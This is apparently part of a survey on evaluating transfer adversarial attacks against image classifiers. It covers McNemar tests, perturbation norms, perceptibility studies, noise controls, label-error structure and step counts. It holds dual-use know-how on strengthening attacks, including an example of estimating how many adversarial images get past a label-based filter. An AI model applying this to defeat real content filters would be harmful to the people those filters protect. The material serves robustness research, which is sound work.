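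Attack A succeeds on 35% of the 1,000 images and attack B on 33%. Both attacks were tested on the same images, and their outcomes differ on only 60 of them, with A succeeding on 40 and B on 20. This makes A's 2-point lead less likely to be chance than if each attack had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 images. In that case, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points, and the lead could easily be chance.

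McNemar's test asks whether such a split is too uneven for chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which uses it to compare safety filters on the same prompts, gives the formula as

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of cases that only one side wins. Here χ² is 20²/60, or 6.7, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. If the attacks were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.8 points.

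The same two success rates could also come from attacks whose outcomes differ on many more images. If A alone succeeded on 150 images and B alone on 130, χ² would be 1.4, and the 2-point lead would be weak evidence that A is better. Readers need the outcomes for each image, or at least b and c, to tell these cases apart.

When the score is an average over models, the comparison is similar. For each image, the difference is the share of models that A fools minus the share that B fools, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N. In the February 2026 benchmark, two gradient-based attacks, GNP and IE-FGSM, average 43.6% and 43.1%. With 1,000 images, a half-point lead would pass the usual threshold only if the standard deviation were below about 8 points, or roughly one of the benchmark's 13 models. The two attacks would therefore have to fool nearly the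 same number of models on most images.

Pairing the two attacks' results by model also improves precision when the models are treated as a sample. IE-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by an average of 5.2 points on the 12 models other than the surrogate. Each attack's success rate varies widely from model to model, but the difference between them varies much less, from 0 to 11 points. The average difference has a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 for MI-FGSM's average success rate. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence that IE-FGSM is the stronger attack than of either attack's success rate on other models.

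Comparing many attacks also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Zhao and colleagues compare 24 attacks, including PGD, which makes 276 possible pairs. Even if all the attacks were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% threshold would flag about 14 as significantly different on average. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks deepfake detectors, uses paired McNemar tests with a stricter threshold to account for its 12 comparisons.

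A difference can be statistically significant in a paired test and still be small. The few-pixel attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is significantly stronger than the standard group of attacks in 8 of 18 settings. The paper also reports the difference in points for every setting, which readers need to judge whether an improvement matters.

### Running the same attack again

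Some attacks use random numbers, for example to choose how to resize an image before each step. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test five times on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class. Sixteen of their 23 transfer attacks gave identical results every time because they contain no randomness. The results of the other seven, including all five that transform the image, had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues also note that none of the original papers on the 23 attacks included statistical analysis.

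These standard deviations are small, but so are many of the differences between attacks. If two attacks each have a standard deviation of 1.3 points from run to run, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Averaging five runs of each would reduce that to 0.8.

A success rate can be imprecise even when repeated runs give identical results, because the 16 attacks without randomness would still score differently on new images. Repeating a run on the same images doesn't measure that error. Five of the 16 attacks generate the perturbations with a trained network, and chance affects how that network turns out. If Zhao and colleagues reused the same trained networks in each run, as the identical results suggest, the test doesn't show how much the rates would change after retraining.

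Repeated runs on the same image do not count as extra images either. *ARMOR++* runs each attack three times on every image, but bases its confidence intervals on the number of images (713 in one of its two test sets), not the total number of runs. It counts an image as a success if at least two of the three runs succeed, which can change the success rate. If every image had a 40% chance of success in each run, the average over runs would be 40%, but only 35% of images would count as successes.

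## What does a fixed L-infinity bound hold equal?

A fixed L-infinity bound limits only the largest change to any one pixel value. Within that bound, attacks can differ in how many values they change and how far they move each one, so two attacks with the same bound can alter an image by very different amounts overall. Many papers nevertheless compare transfer attacks at ε = 16/255 as if this made their perturbations equally large.

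The L2 distance measures that overall amount. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has n = 150,528 pixel values, it is largest when every value moves by the full ε:

ε√n = (16/255) × √150,528 ≈ 24.3.

An attack that changes only one value in a 224 × 224 RGB image by 16/255 has an L2 distance of 0.063, which is 388 times smaller than if it changed every value by that amount. Both attacks meet the L-infinity bound exactly, so the bound does not hold L2 distance equal. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) use a one-pixel attack to make the same point in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*.

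L2 distances grow with image size, so it helps to divide them by √n. This gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a kind of typical change per pixel value, which is on the same scale as ε and cannot exceed it. Under a bound of 16 levels, the RMS change is 16 levels for the first attack above and 0.04 levels for the second.

### How much real attacks change an image

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, which ran 23 transfer attacks and PGD at 16/255, shows how much the RMS change varies in practice. They report image quality as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is measured in decibels and falls as the change grows. Its definition is PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS), so

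RMS = 255 · 10^(−PSNR/20).

PGD's PSNR of 28.1 therefore corresponds to an RMS change of about 10 levels. The table also gives LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the two images and is zero when the images are identical. The last two columns are success rates for examples made on ResNet-50.

| Attack | PSNR | RMS change (levels) | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on ViT |
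|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 10.0 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | 28.0 | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| NI | 26.0 | 12.7 | 0.300 | 87.2% | 31.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 14.6 | 0.290 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| RFA | 24.5 | 15.1 | 0.226 | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| CDA | 24.2 | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2% | 82.1% |

The RMS figures are approximate because they come from converting an average PSNR, not from averaging the RMS changes of individual images. For two images with RMS changes of 8 and 12 levels, the conversion gives 9.8 instead of 10. This error is small compared with the differences between attacks. CDA, which generates its perturbations with a trained network, changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum the bound allows, while PGD's typical change is less than two-thirds of that maximum.

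All 23 transfer attacks distort the image more than PGD does by both PSNR and LPIPS, although DI barely does so. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current transfer attacks give up some invisibility to improve transfer. Some attacks rank differently on the two measures. RFA changes pixel values more than NI does but has a lower LPIPS score, perhaps because its smooth perturbations leave more of the image's structure intact.

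Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of adversarial images and say which image in each pair had higher visual quality, or whether the two were similar. The students rated the attacks that use a trained generator, including CDA, worst. The pairs came from only ten photographs, and the students already knew about adversarial examples, so the study is better evidence of how the attacks rank than of what an ordinary viewer would notice. In another test, a classifier trained on the altered images identified which of the 24 attacks had produced an image with 60% accuracy, compared with 4% for guessing, so the same bound evidently allows very different perturbations.

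### Does a larger total change explain better transfer?

Chen and colleagues argue that larger changes to the image within the same bound explain part of the progress in this field. They tested seven optimisation methods (ways of turning gradients into steps) on four surrogates and nine target models, always with a bound of 16 levels. They ran each method until the surrogate's loss reached the same value. The methods that had changed the image more by that point mostly transferred better.

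That is only a correlation, so they also varied the size of the changes directly. When they rewarded each method for making larger changes, with the surrogate's loss still held equal, transfer rose for every method. When they stopped every method at an RMS change of 15 levels, nearly all transferred about equally well.

In ordinary use, according to Chen and colleagues, PGD has an RMS change of about 7 levels and its momentum versions about 12, or 70% more. FGSM moves every value by the full 16 levels, or 130% more. Besides overfitting, this may help to explain why single-step FGSM transferred to VGG-16 better than its iterated form did. (PGD's 7 levels here and 10 in Zhao and colleagues' test probably reflect different step sizes and numbers of steps, so even one attack has no fixed size at a given ε.)

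The explanation does not cover every attack. All seven methods that Chen and colleagues compared are optimisers, and none of them transforms the image as DI does. In the table above, DI's RMS change is only 2% larger than PGD's, yet it gains 19 points on DenseNet-121 and 16 on ViT. MI-FGSM's change is 46% larger than PGD's, but it gains only 6 and 10 points on the same models. RFA makes an even larger change and does slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet-121. The methods also cannot differ much in the test at 15 levels, since nearly every pixel value must be close to the edge of the box.

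Chen and colleagues propose that papers report both norms, and preferably hold both equal. Anyone can compute the L2 distance from the existing images without running the attacks again. Reporting it would show that DI changes images in a better direction, while some of MI-FGSM's gain may come from changing them more.

### One bound is one point on a curve

A success rate at ε = 16/255 also leaves open what happens at other bounds. Suppose we run two invented attacks at several values of ε:

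| ε | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0% | 30% | 48% | 58% | 65% |
| Attack B | 0% | 12% | 35% | 60% | 78% |

As ε increases, A's curve rises quickly and then flattens, while B's rises slowly at first and keeps climbing. If we join the points with straight lines, the curves cross at about 11.5/255. A is 13 points better at 8/255 and B is 13 points better at 16/255, so two papers that each test at one of these bounds would correctly report opposite rankings.

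The ranking of real attacks can also change with the bound. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests on undefended models at 8/255, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They describe the results as consistent with those at 16/255, but the order of DI and CDA reverses on all four targets.

| Target model | DI at 8/255 | CDA at 8/255 | DI at 16/255 | CDA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 91.6% | 45.4% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
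| VGG-19 | 92.6% | 69.4% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 46.4% | 34.4% | 69.8% | 97.8% |
| ViT | 20.7% | 15.9% | 36.9% | 82.1% |
| Mean | 62.8% | 41.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% |

DI leads CDA by nearly 22 points at the smaller bound and trails it by 18 at the larger one. Perturbation size alone can't explain the reversal, because CDA makes the larger RMS change at both bounds (7.7 levels against 5.4 at 8/255). One possible cause is that CDA's generator learned to make perturbations for a bound of 10 levels, and a bound of 8 clips them. RFA is also weak at 8/255, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its surrogate's adversarial training at that bound.

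The ranking of defences can also change with ε. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, TRADES and PGD-AT, under white-box attack. TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and PGD-AT at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255).

How often this happens is less clear. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defended models with strong white-box attacks. All ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the L-infinity ranking as ε varied. But they found only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves crossed above the usual reference bound (4/255 for ImageNet). Most of the reordering presumably happens at smaller bounds, where a model's accuracy on unaltered images still matters a lot.

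### Scores that use more than one bound

The most direct remedy is to publish the whole curve. Let d_i be the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds on image i. The curve is then

S(ε) = #[d_i ≤ ε] / N.

Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation, so a single run gives every d_i. Most transfer attacks take ε as a setting, and for these Dong, Fu and colleagues search for d_i by repeatedly halving the range of ε that could contain it. Each value of ε they try needs a fresh attack. The appendix to their paper specifies 10 iterations for transfer attacks and 20 for white-box ones. If the search takes eight tries, it needs eight times as much computation as a test at one bound. It also has to be repeated for every target model, since each has its own d_i.

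Searching for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds assumes that the attack also succeeds at every larger ε. This may not hold for transfer attacks, because a larger bound can lead the attack to a perturbation that fools the surrogate but not the target. Running the attack at a few fixed bounds avoids this assumption and allows the same adversarial images to be tested on every target. The 2017 competition used four bounds but averaged the results over them, so its scores don't show how the success rate changes with ε.

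*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to good practice, recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. This also helps to detect faulty attacks. An attack with no limit on the change could replace the whole image, so a curve that levels off at 70% suggests that the attack is faulty. The guide recommends the mean or median distance as the best single number for attacks without a bound.

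The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge used the median distance to limit the influence of outliers (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). Failures count as very large distances, but they don't distort the median as long as they make up less than half of the results. However, the median describes only the point where an attack reaches 50% success. In the invented example, A reaches 50% at about 8.8/255 and B at about 10.4/255, so A has the better median even though B has a much higher success rate at 16/255. Finding small perturbations is also easier with access to the target, and the challenge allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image. An attacker who can't query the target can't know when to stop.

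A median distance and a fixed bound can rank the same models differently. In Dong, Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with iterated FGSM, the defence RSE had a larger median distance than the defence Convex, 0.018 against 0.016 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. But at a bound of 8/255, RSE's accuracy was 23.5% and Convex's was 34.3%. Convex misclassifies about a third of the unaltered images. If those count as having a distance of zero, they lower its median, even though the images it classifies correctly are harder to attack.

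Averaging over the accuracy curve uses more information than choosing one ε. Scionis and colleagues divide the area under a model's accuracy curve by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best model in the pool. However, the score changes when someone adds a stronger model to the pool. The largest version of their test also allows 12,000 passes through the model for each image. An area also gives weight to bounds that a reader may not care about. For example, attack A averages 42% and B 36.5% between 0 and 16/255, but these averages don't show how either attack performs at 16/255.

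Researchers can also set a separate fixed bound for each model. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) chose ε so that the best attack would leave each model with roughly 50% accuracy. Attacks are easier to tell apart at such a bound than at one where they all succeed or all fail. For untargeted white-box attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, ε was 0.0006, or about 0.15 of one pixel level. PGD left the model with 51.0% accuracy, and the paper's new attack left it with 37.0%. At 16/255, both attacks would probably succeed on nearly every image, so this difference would disappear.

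An ordinary image file can't store a change of 0.15 levels, though, so the result is weak evidence about pictures an attacker could send. The bounds in that study also range up to 0.35, for a defended MNIST model. An average over models with such different bounds would not describe any one attacker, and a new attack much stronger than the old ones would require new bounds.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, object to the success rate for a different reason. A robust surrogate takes a large change to fool, and a change that large may fool a weaker target whatever its direction. They therefore use the surrogate only to find a direction, and then measure how far the image must move in that direction before the target makes an error. They compare this distance with two others, one for white-box attacks on the target and one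 for black-box attacks, which may query the target but not inspect it. If D stands for the mean RMS change each needs, their score is

T = (D_black − D_transfer) / (D_black − D_white).

If black-box attacks need 8.5 levels on average, white-box attacks 0.5 and the transfer attack 4.5, the score is (8.5 − 4.5)/(8.5 − 0.5), or 0.5. A score of 1 means transfer works as well as full access to the target, and a negative score means it works worse than querying.

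Across 48 models and 100 images, the average score was below zero for all three transfer attacks that Maho and colleagues tried. An attacker who could pick the best surrogate for each target did better than the black-box attacks, but the score stayed below 0.5. These scores make transfer look much less alarming than success rates of 80% or 90% at a bound of 16 levels do. Part of the contrast comes from comparing transfer with black-box attacks that could each make 2,000 queries per image. The method also needs four white-box and three black-box attacks on every target, plus further queries to find the distance along the surrogate's direction, so nobody could apply it in full to a commercial service whose weights are secret.

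The bound can vary by image. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, raise ε in steps until the altered image fools a separate validation model. Their score multiplies each success by a reward that shrinks as the perturbation grows. How much to reduce the reward for a given amount of distortion is a judgment, and a different choice could change which attack scores highest.

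A fixed bound has advantages over these alternatives. Anyone with the original and altered files can check it by finding the largest difference between them. It holds for every image, not only on average, and an organiser can enforce it by clipping. It needs no access to the target beyond the final test, and new results can be compared with years of published results at 16/255. The easiest improvement is to keep it and add the RMS change and a second bound, such as 8/255. The second bound doubles the compute needed to run the attacks, but it would have been enough to reveal the reversal between DI and CDA.

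### Can people see the change?

Researchers originally capped the size of the perturbation so that a person would not notice it. Whether a cap of 16/255 keeps it unnoticed depends on the attack, the image and how the person views the image.

People often notice the perturbation when they can compare the altered picture with the original. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) reports a test in which 36 people rated the difference between paired original and altered pictures as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The mean rating was below 2 for bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255, and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. By this test, perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255 are fairly inconspicuous, while those of 16/255 are plainly visible.

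Viewers find it harder to spot alterations when they see only one version of an image. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked at 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order. They identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, although they knew some of the images were altered. How well they did also depends on how often they called unaltered images altered. If that rate was 20%, then 27.4% is not far above guessing.

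The same paper tested four attacks at 16/255 by showing ten people 40 altered images and asking them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of two versions of M-Attack. Attacks under the same bound can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are, although these percentages don't measure how often people would notice each attack, because the participants had to choose exactly half of the images.

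Authors disagree about what counts as a small change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image when introducing participants to a detection test, whereas transfer researchers treat 8/255 as a modest bound. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance does not prove that people can't see the change.

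A study may find no significant difference between real and altered images simply because it had too few participants. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if there is enough evidence that the two kinds of image get nearly the same ratings. Participants rate each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the two means must lie within 0.2 points of each other. Across 346 participants, all six attacks failed the test. The closest had a mean of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same experiment.

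Those six attacks recolour or regenerate the picture and obey no L-infinity bound, so their failure does not show that 8/255 or 16/255 is visible. The method would work just as well for bounded attacks and would cost about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 image-quality measures with the human ratings, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3. This is a reason not to rely heavily on small differences in measures like LPIPS. The measures may match human judgement better for bounded attacks, since the students in Zhao and colleagues' study broadly agreed with the measures about which attacks looked worst.

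### Does the true label survive?

A visible change makes the success rate misleading only if it removes or replaces the object, because the original label y is then no longer correct.

Under an L-infinity bound of ε, an attack can raise or lower each pixel value by up to ε, so it can erase any contrast of up to 2ε. That is 8 levels at 4/255, 16 at 8/255 and 32 at 16/255. For example, a grey kerb with a pixel value of 120 might lie against snow with a value of 140. With a bound of 10/255, an attack can brighten the kerb by 10 levels and darken the snow by 10, which removes the edge. An attack can also draw a faint new shape on a plain background, with a contrast of up to 2ε.

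*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows both effects in one photograph of a bobsled, where a 16/255 attack on a robust model erased the kerb beside the track and printed faint images on the white background. The paper suggests that 16/255 is large enough to affect human perception. It supports this hypothesis with striking examples but does not measure how often people would change the label. Most photographed objects have outlines with far more contrast than 32 levels, so the label probably survives in the great majority of cases, with exceptions among small, pale or camouflaged objects.

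One direct check would be to have people label a sample of the altered images without seeing the originals. If they no longer saw the labelled object in 3% of the images, up to 3 percentage points of the success rate would be doubtful. The same people would also need to label the unaltered images, because many ImageNet labels are wrong before any attack.

### Random noise of the same size

Even if the perturbation doesn't change an image's correct label, a model might misclassify the image because any perturbation of that size causes errors. A noise control tests for this by replacing the attack's perturbation with a random one of the same size and measuring the error rate again.

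The noise should match the attack in both ε and L2 norm. Noise that moves every value up or down by 16 levels has the right bound for PGD, but its RMS change is 16 instead of about 10, so it is too strong. A simple way to match both is to keep the size of each change the attack made and flip its sign at random. Both norms stay the same, apart from small differences where values are clipped at the ends of the scale.

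The linear argument from the first section predicts a large gap between the attack and this control. The attack's effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. With random directions, most of the contributions cancel, so the typical effect grows only with √n. For a 224-by-224 RGB image, the typical random effect is about 388 times smaller than the attack's. Real networks are not linear, so the prediction needs testing.

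Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST results fit this, since noise as large as their enlarged perturbations caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. Comparable figures for ImageNet models at 16/255 are hard to find. The organisers of the 2018 challenge listed Gaussian noise among their baseline attacks but gave no success rates for it in their proposal, and the weakest baseline in Zhao and colleagues' tables is PGD rather than noise.

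The control would also account for much of the clean error in a raw success rate. Suppose a target model mislabels 22% of unaltered images, 25% of images with added noise and 40% of attacked images. Then 22 of the 40 points are clean error, 3 come from disturbing the image at all, and 15 depend on the direction the attack found.

Randomly flipping the directions of the pixel changes turns a smooth perturbation into fine grain, which may affect a network less. A second control would add the intact perturbation to a different photograph from the one it was computed for. If the success rate hardly fell, the attack would be working as a general-purpose texture and not as a change specific to each image. This might well be true of CDA, since the target classified nearly all of its images as "harp".

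## What does untargeted success show?

An attack could score almost perfectly by making every picture unreadable. Suppose a model with ImageNet's 1,000 labels learns nothing from the altered images and guesses, with each label equally likely. The guess is wrong 99.9% of the time, and every wrong guess counts as an untargeted success. It matches a target class chosen in advance only 0.1% of the time. With C labels, the chance rates are

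untargeted = 1 − 1/C and targeted = 1/C.

If a classifier picked labels uniformly at random on MNIST, which has ten labels, the untargeted success rate would be 90% and the targeted rate 10%. With two labels, both rates would be 50%, because the only wrong label is also the target.

A model guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so a high untargeted success rate doesn't show whether the attack steered the model to a wrong answer or only removed the information it needed. A rate above 99.9% would be evidence of steering, but 1,000 test images are too few to establish one, because a guessing model would get all of them wrong about 37% of the time.

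Targeted success is easier to interpret because it rarely happens by chance. On 500 images, a model guessing at random would hit the target class 0.5 times on average, and three or more times only about 1.4% of the time. A targeted rate of 1%, or five hits, is therefore good evidence of steering. However, a disrupted model may output a few labels disproportionately often, like the classifier that labelled nearly every CDA image "harp". Researchers can check for this by scoring the same altered images against shuffled target classes. If the rate stays the same, the attack isn't steering each image to its own target.

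### Where the wrong labels land

The wrong labels produced by untargeted attacks are rarely random. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) observes that these attacks tend to make models label cats as dogs, and suggests that the errors follow the similarity between classes. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) found a related pattern on Places-365, a dataset of scenes with 365 labels. After untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the new label was the model's original second choice 41.10% of the time with FGSM and 65.79% of the time with DeepFool, whereas a random wrong label would match it 0.3% of the time.

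The pattern is similar when adversarial examples transfer to another model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) reused the PGD and C&W examples from their study of 19,025 images. Of the 289,244 examples that fooled a different model, 71.1% received one of the top five labels predicted for the unaltered image. Wrong labels chosen at random would be among those five 0.4% of the time.

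ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. This let Ozbulak and colleagues count how often the wrong label came from the same group as the right one. The last column below shows how often this would happen if the wrong labels were random.

| Group of the original image | Labels in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
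| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Errors from one canine label to another account for 45,089 of the transferred examples, or almost 16%. In these cases the model retains some information about the picture, since it still assigns a canine label.

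The errors on mechanisms were less arbitrary than the low figure makes them look. WordNet groups objects by what they are for, so two mechanisms may look nothing alike, and 63.8% of the errors still fell within the top five predictions for the original image.

These shares may not carry over to other attacks. PGD ran at ε = 38/255, and both attacks targeted a chosen class, although the study counted any wrong label. The researchers also stopped each attack once it succeeded, which probably favours labels close to the original. An attack that keeps going can push an image much further from its original class.

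### What related-class errors mean for harm

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. They recommend considering the class hierarchy, but they do not measure harm, which depends on what a system does with the label.

A filter might block an image if its label belongs to a banned group. About 84% of the transferred errors in the study would get an image past the filter if the group is weapons, but only about 15% would if it is canines. An attack with a 60% untargeted rate on dog pictures would then get about 9% of them past the canine filter. The success rate against such a filter should therefore count only errors where the new label falls outside the banned group.

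More generally, a tester can give each kind of error a cost, c(y, f(x′)), and report the average:

expected cost = (1/N) · Σ_i c(y_i, f(x′_i)).

The raw untargeted rate is the special case in which every error has a penalty of 1 and every correct answer has a penalty of 0. Distance in the hierarchy is a poor substitute for these penalties, because some confusions between closely related classes are dangerous. ImageNet's fungi include the gyromitra, which is poisonous, and hen-of-the-woods, which people eat.

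Some researchers have adopted stricter rules for particular tests. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) attacked a picture of a rifle on Google Cloud Vision and did not count a closely related label as an error. By that standard, changing the label from "tabby cat" to "Persian cat" would not count either.

Targeted rates have the opposite problem, because they give no credit for a near miss. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), which alters pictures by drawing straight lines on them, notes anecdotally that failed targeted attacks often land close to the target class. For example, an image aimed at "tarantula" might be classified as "barn spider". The targeted rate counts this as a failure, even if the attacker only needed the model to see a spider.

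### The July 2026 experiment

Hanrui Wang and colleagues (July 2026) tested how much an attack's success rate depends on the goal and the bound. They used 500 images from the 2017 competition's development set that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. They computed adversarial examples on a standard ResNet-50 and tested them on standard ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B models. The table gives success rates averaged over those three models.

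| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OPS ranks first in every column, but the order of the other attacks varies. BFA is second and MEF fourth at the larger untargeted bound, and they swap ranks at the smaller one.

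Changing the surrogate had an even larger effect. When the researchers ran PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B, the attack's average untargeted success rate at 16/255 rose from 6.2% to 78.5%. The second figure averages four targets instead of three because the standard ResNet-50 was now a target too, but the rate on the original three is similar, at 78.3%. One of those three is a standard Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. Without it, the average still rose from 5.9% to 69.7%.

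### Does the common protocol overstate transfer?

Hanrui Wang and colleagues conclude that untargeted tests at 16/255 can overstate "genuine" transfer, meaning success that comes from weaknesses the models share. They argue that a change of up to 16 levels may simply degrade the picture, which would reduce accuracy on many models even if they shared no weakness. They recommend untargeted tests at 4/255 as the main protocol and targeted tests at 16/255 as an additional check.

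The drop in OPS's success rate from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't prove this, because a smaller bound weakens any attack, including one that exploits a shared weakness. If OPS's success rate rose in proportion to ε, roughly as Dong and colleagues found for their own attack, it would be 18.0% at 4/255, not far from the measured 14.3%.

PGD's 6.2% is evidence against the degradation explanation. PGD could change every pixel by up to 16 levels, yet the three targets still gave the right label about 94% of the time, so a large budget alone is not enough to make these models fail. But PGD often changes an image less than other attacks do under the same bound, and its fine-grained pattern may do less damage than a smoother one, so part of OPS's success could still come from degradation.

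Hanrui Wang and colleagues take the robust Swin-B result as a sign that the common protocol is too permissive. Another possible explanation is that the perturbations transfer well because robust models rely on features that other models also use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that surrogates trained to resist small perturbations substantially improved targeted transfer, even from convolutional networks to transformers. Degradation alone would rarely produce the chosen label. Hanrui Wang and colleagues also argue that perturbations from robust models concentrate on meaningful parts of the image and can therefore affect standard models.

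A targeted attack from the robust Swin-B would help decide between these readings, but the paper doesn't report one. It also has no noise control for classifiers, so we can't tell how much of OPS's 71.9% comes from degradation.

The smaller bound is still useful, since it leaves less room for degradation, and high success rates remain possible under it. An attack by the same team averaged 80.4% untargeted success at 4/255 against the undefended classifier and eight defences that clean the image first. But the surrogate and the targets all used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so this was an easier test than transfer between different classifiers.

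The researchers also questioned whether a shared architecture explains transfer. At 4/255, none of the seven attacks transferred more than 2.2% of the time from a standard ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one, or more than 6.4% in the other direction. This supports their view that a shared architecture alone isn't enough for transfer. Testing two separately trained standard ResNet-50s would have shown how much a shared architecture helps when the models don't also differ in robustness.

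### How many steps does a targeted attack need?

The targeted rates in the July 2026 experiment may be low partly because the attacks stopped too early. The settings table lists 10 steps for both untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers. But according to the text, these attacks follow the settings of TransferAttack, the code library behind the February 2026 benchmark. That benchmark uses 300 steps for targeted attacks.

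The white-box rates suggest that some attacks fell short even on the surrogate. At 16/255, targeted PGD and OPS succeeded there at least 99% of the time, but BFA succeeded only 27.0% of the time and AWT 13.6%. Hanrui Wang and colleagues infer that the drop mainly reflects weaker transfer, because white-box rates stayed high in many cases. That inference is reasonable for PGD and OPS. AWT's targeted rate of 0.0% on other models is weak evidence about transfer, because the attack seldom worked on its own surrogate.

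Another warning sign is that FAP's targeted white-box success rate fell from 94.0% at ε = 4/255 to 73.0% at 16/255. Every image allowed under the smaller bound is also allowed under the larger one, so an attack that searched well enough could not do worse under the larger bound. The step size was a quarter of ε, so the steps were larger at 16/255 and may have overshot.

The best evidence on the number of steps comes from *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2021). The 2026 paper on matching pictures with captions is a different paper whose title begins the same way. Zhao, Liu and Larson ran targeted attacks at 16/255 with three loss functions, each combined with momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing. The table shows success rates for examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121.

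| Loss function | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

For targeted attacks, the three methods are within 3 points of one another after 20 steps, but the best leads the worst by 30 points after 300. Untargeted attacks converge much faster, which may explain why researchers had used the same short runs for targeted ones.

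Stopping attacks early can reverse their ranking. In a test with several surrogates that resembled the target, Po+Trip averaged 56.8% success after 20 steps and cross-entropy averaged 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy averaged 87.7% and Po+Trip 84.4%.

Zhao, Liu and Larson explain the advantage of the logit loss through its gradient. A model computes a raw score, or logit, z_t for the target class and converts it into a probability p_t. The gradients of the two losses with respect to z_t are

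cross-entropy: p_t − 1; logit: −1.

Once the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to −0.01, while the logit gradient is unchanged. The logit attack therefore keeps raising the target logit beyond this point, which helps it succeed on other models. This explanation may be incomplete, because these attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so its size shouldn't matter until it rounds to zero.

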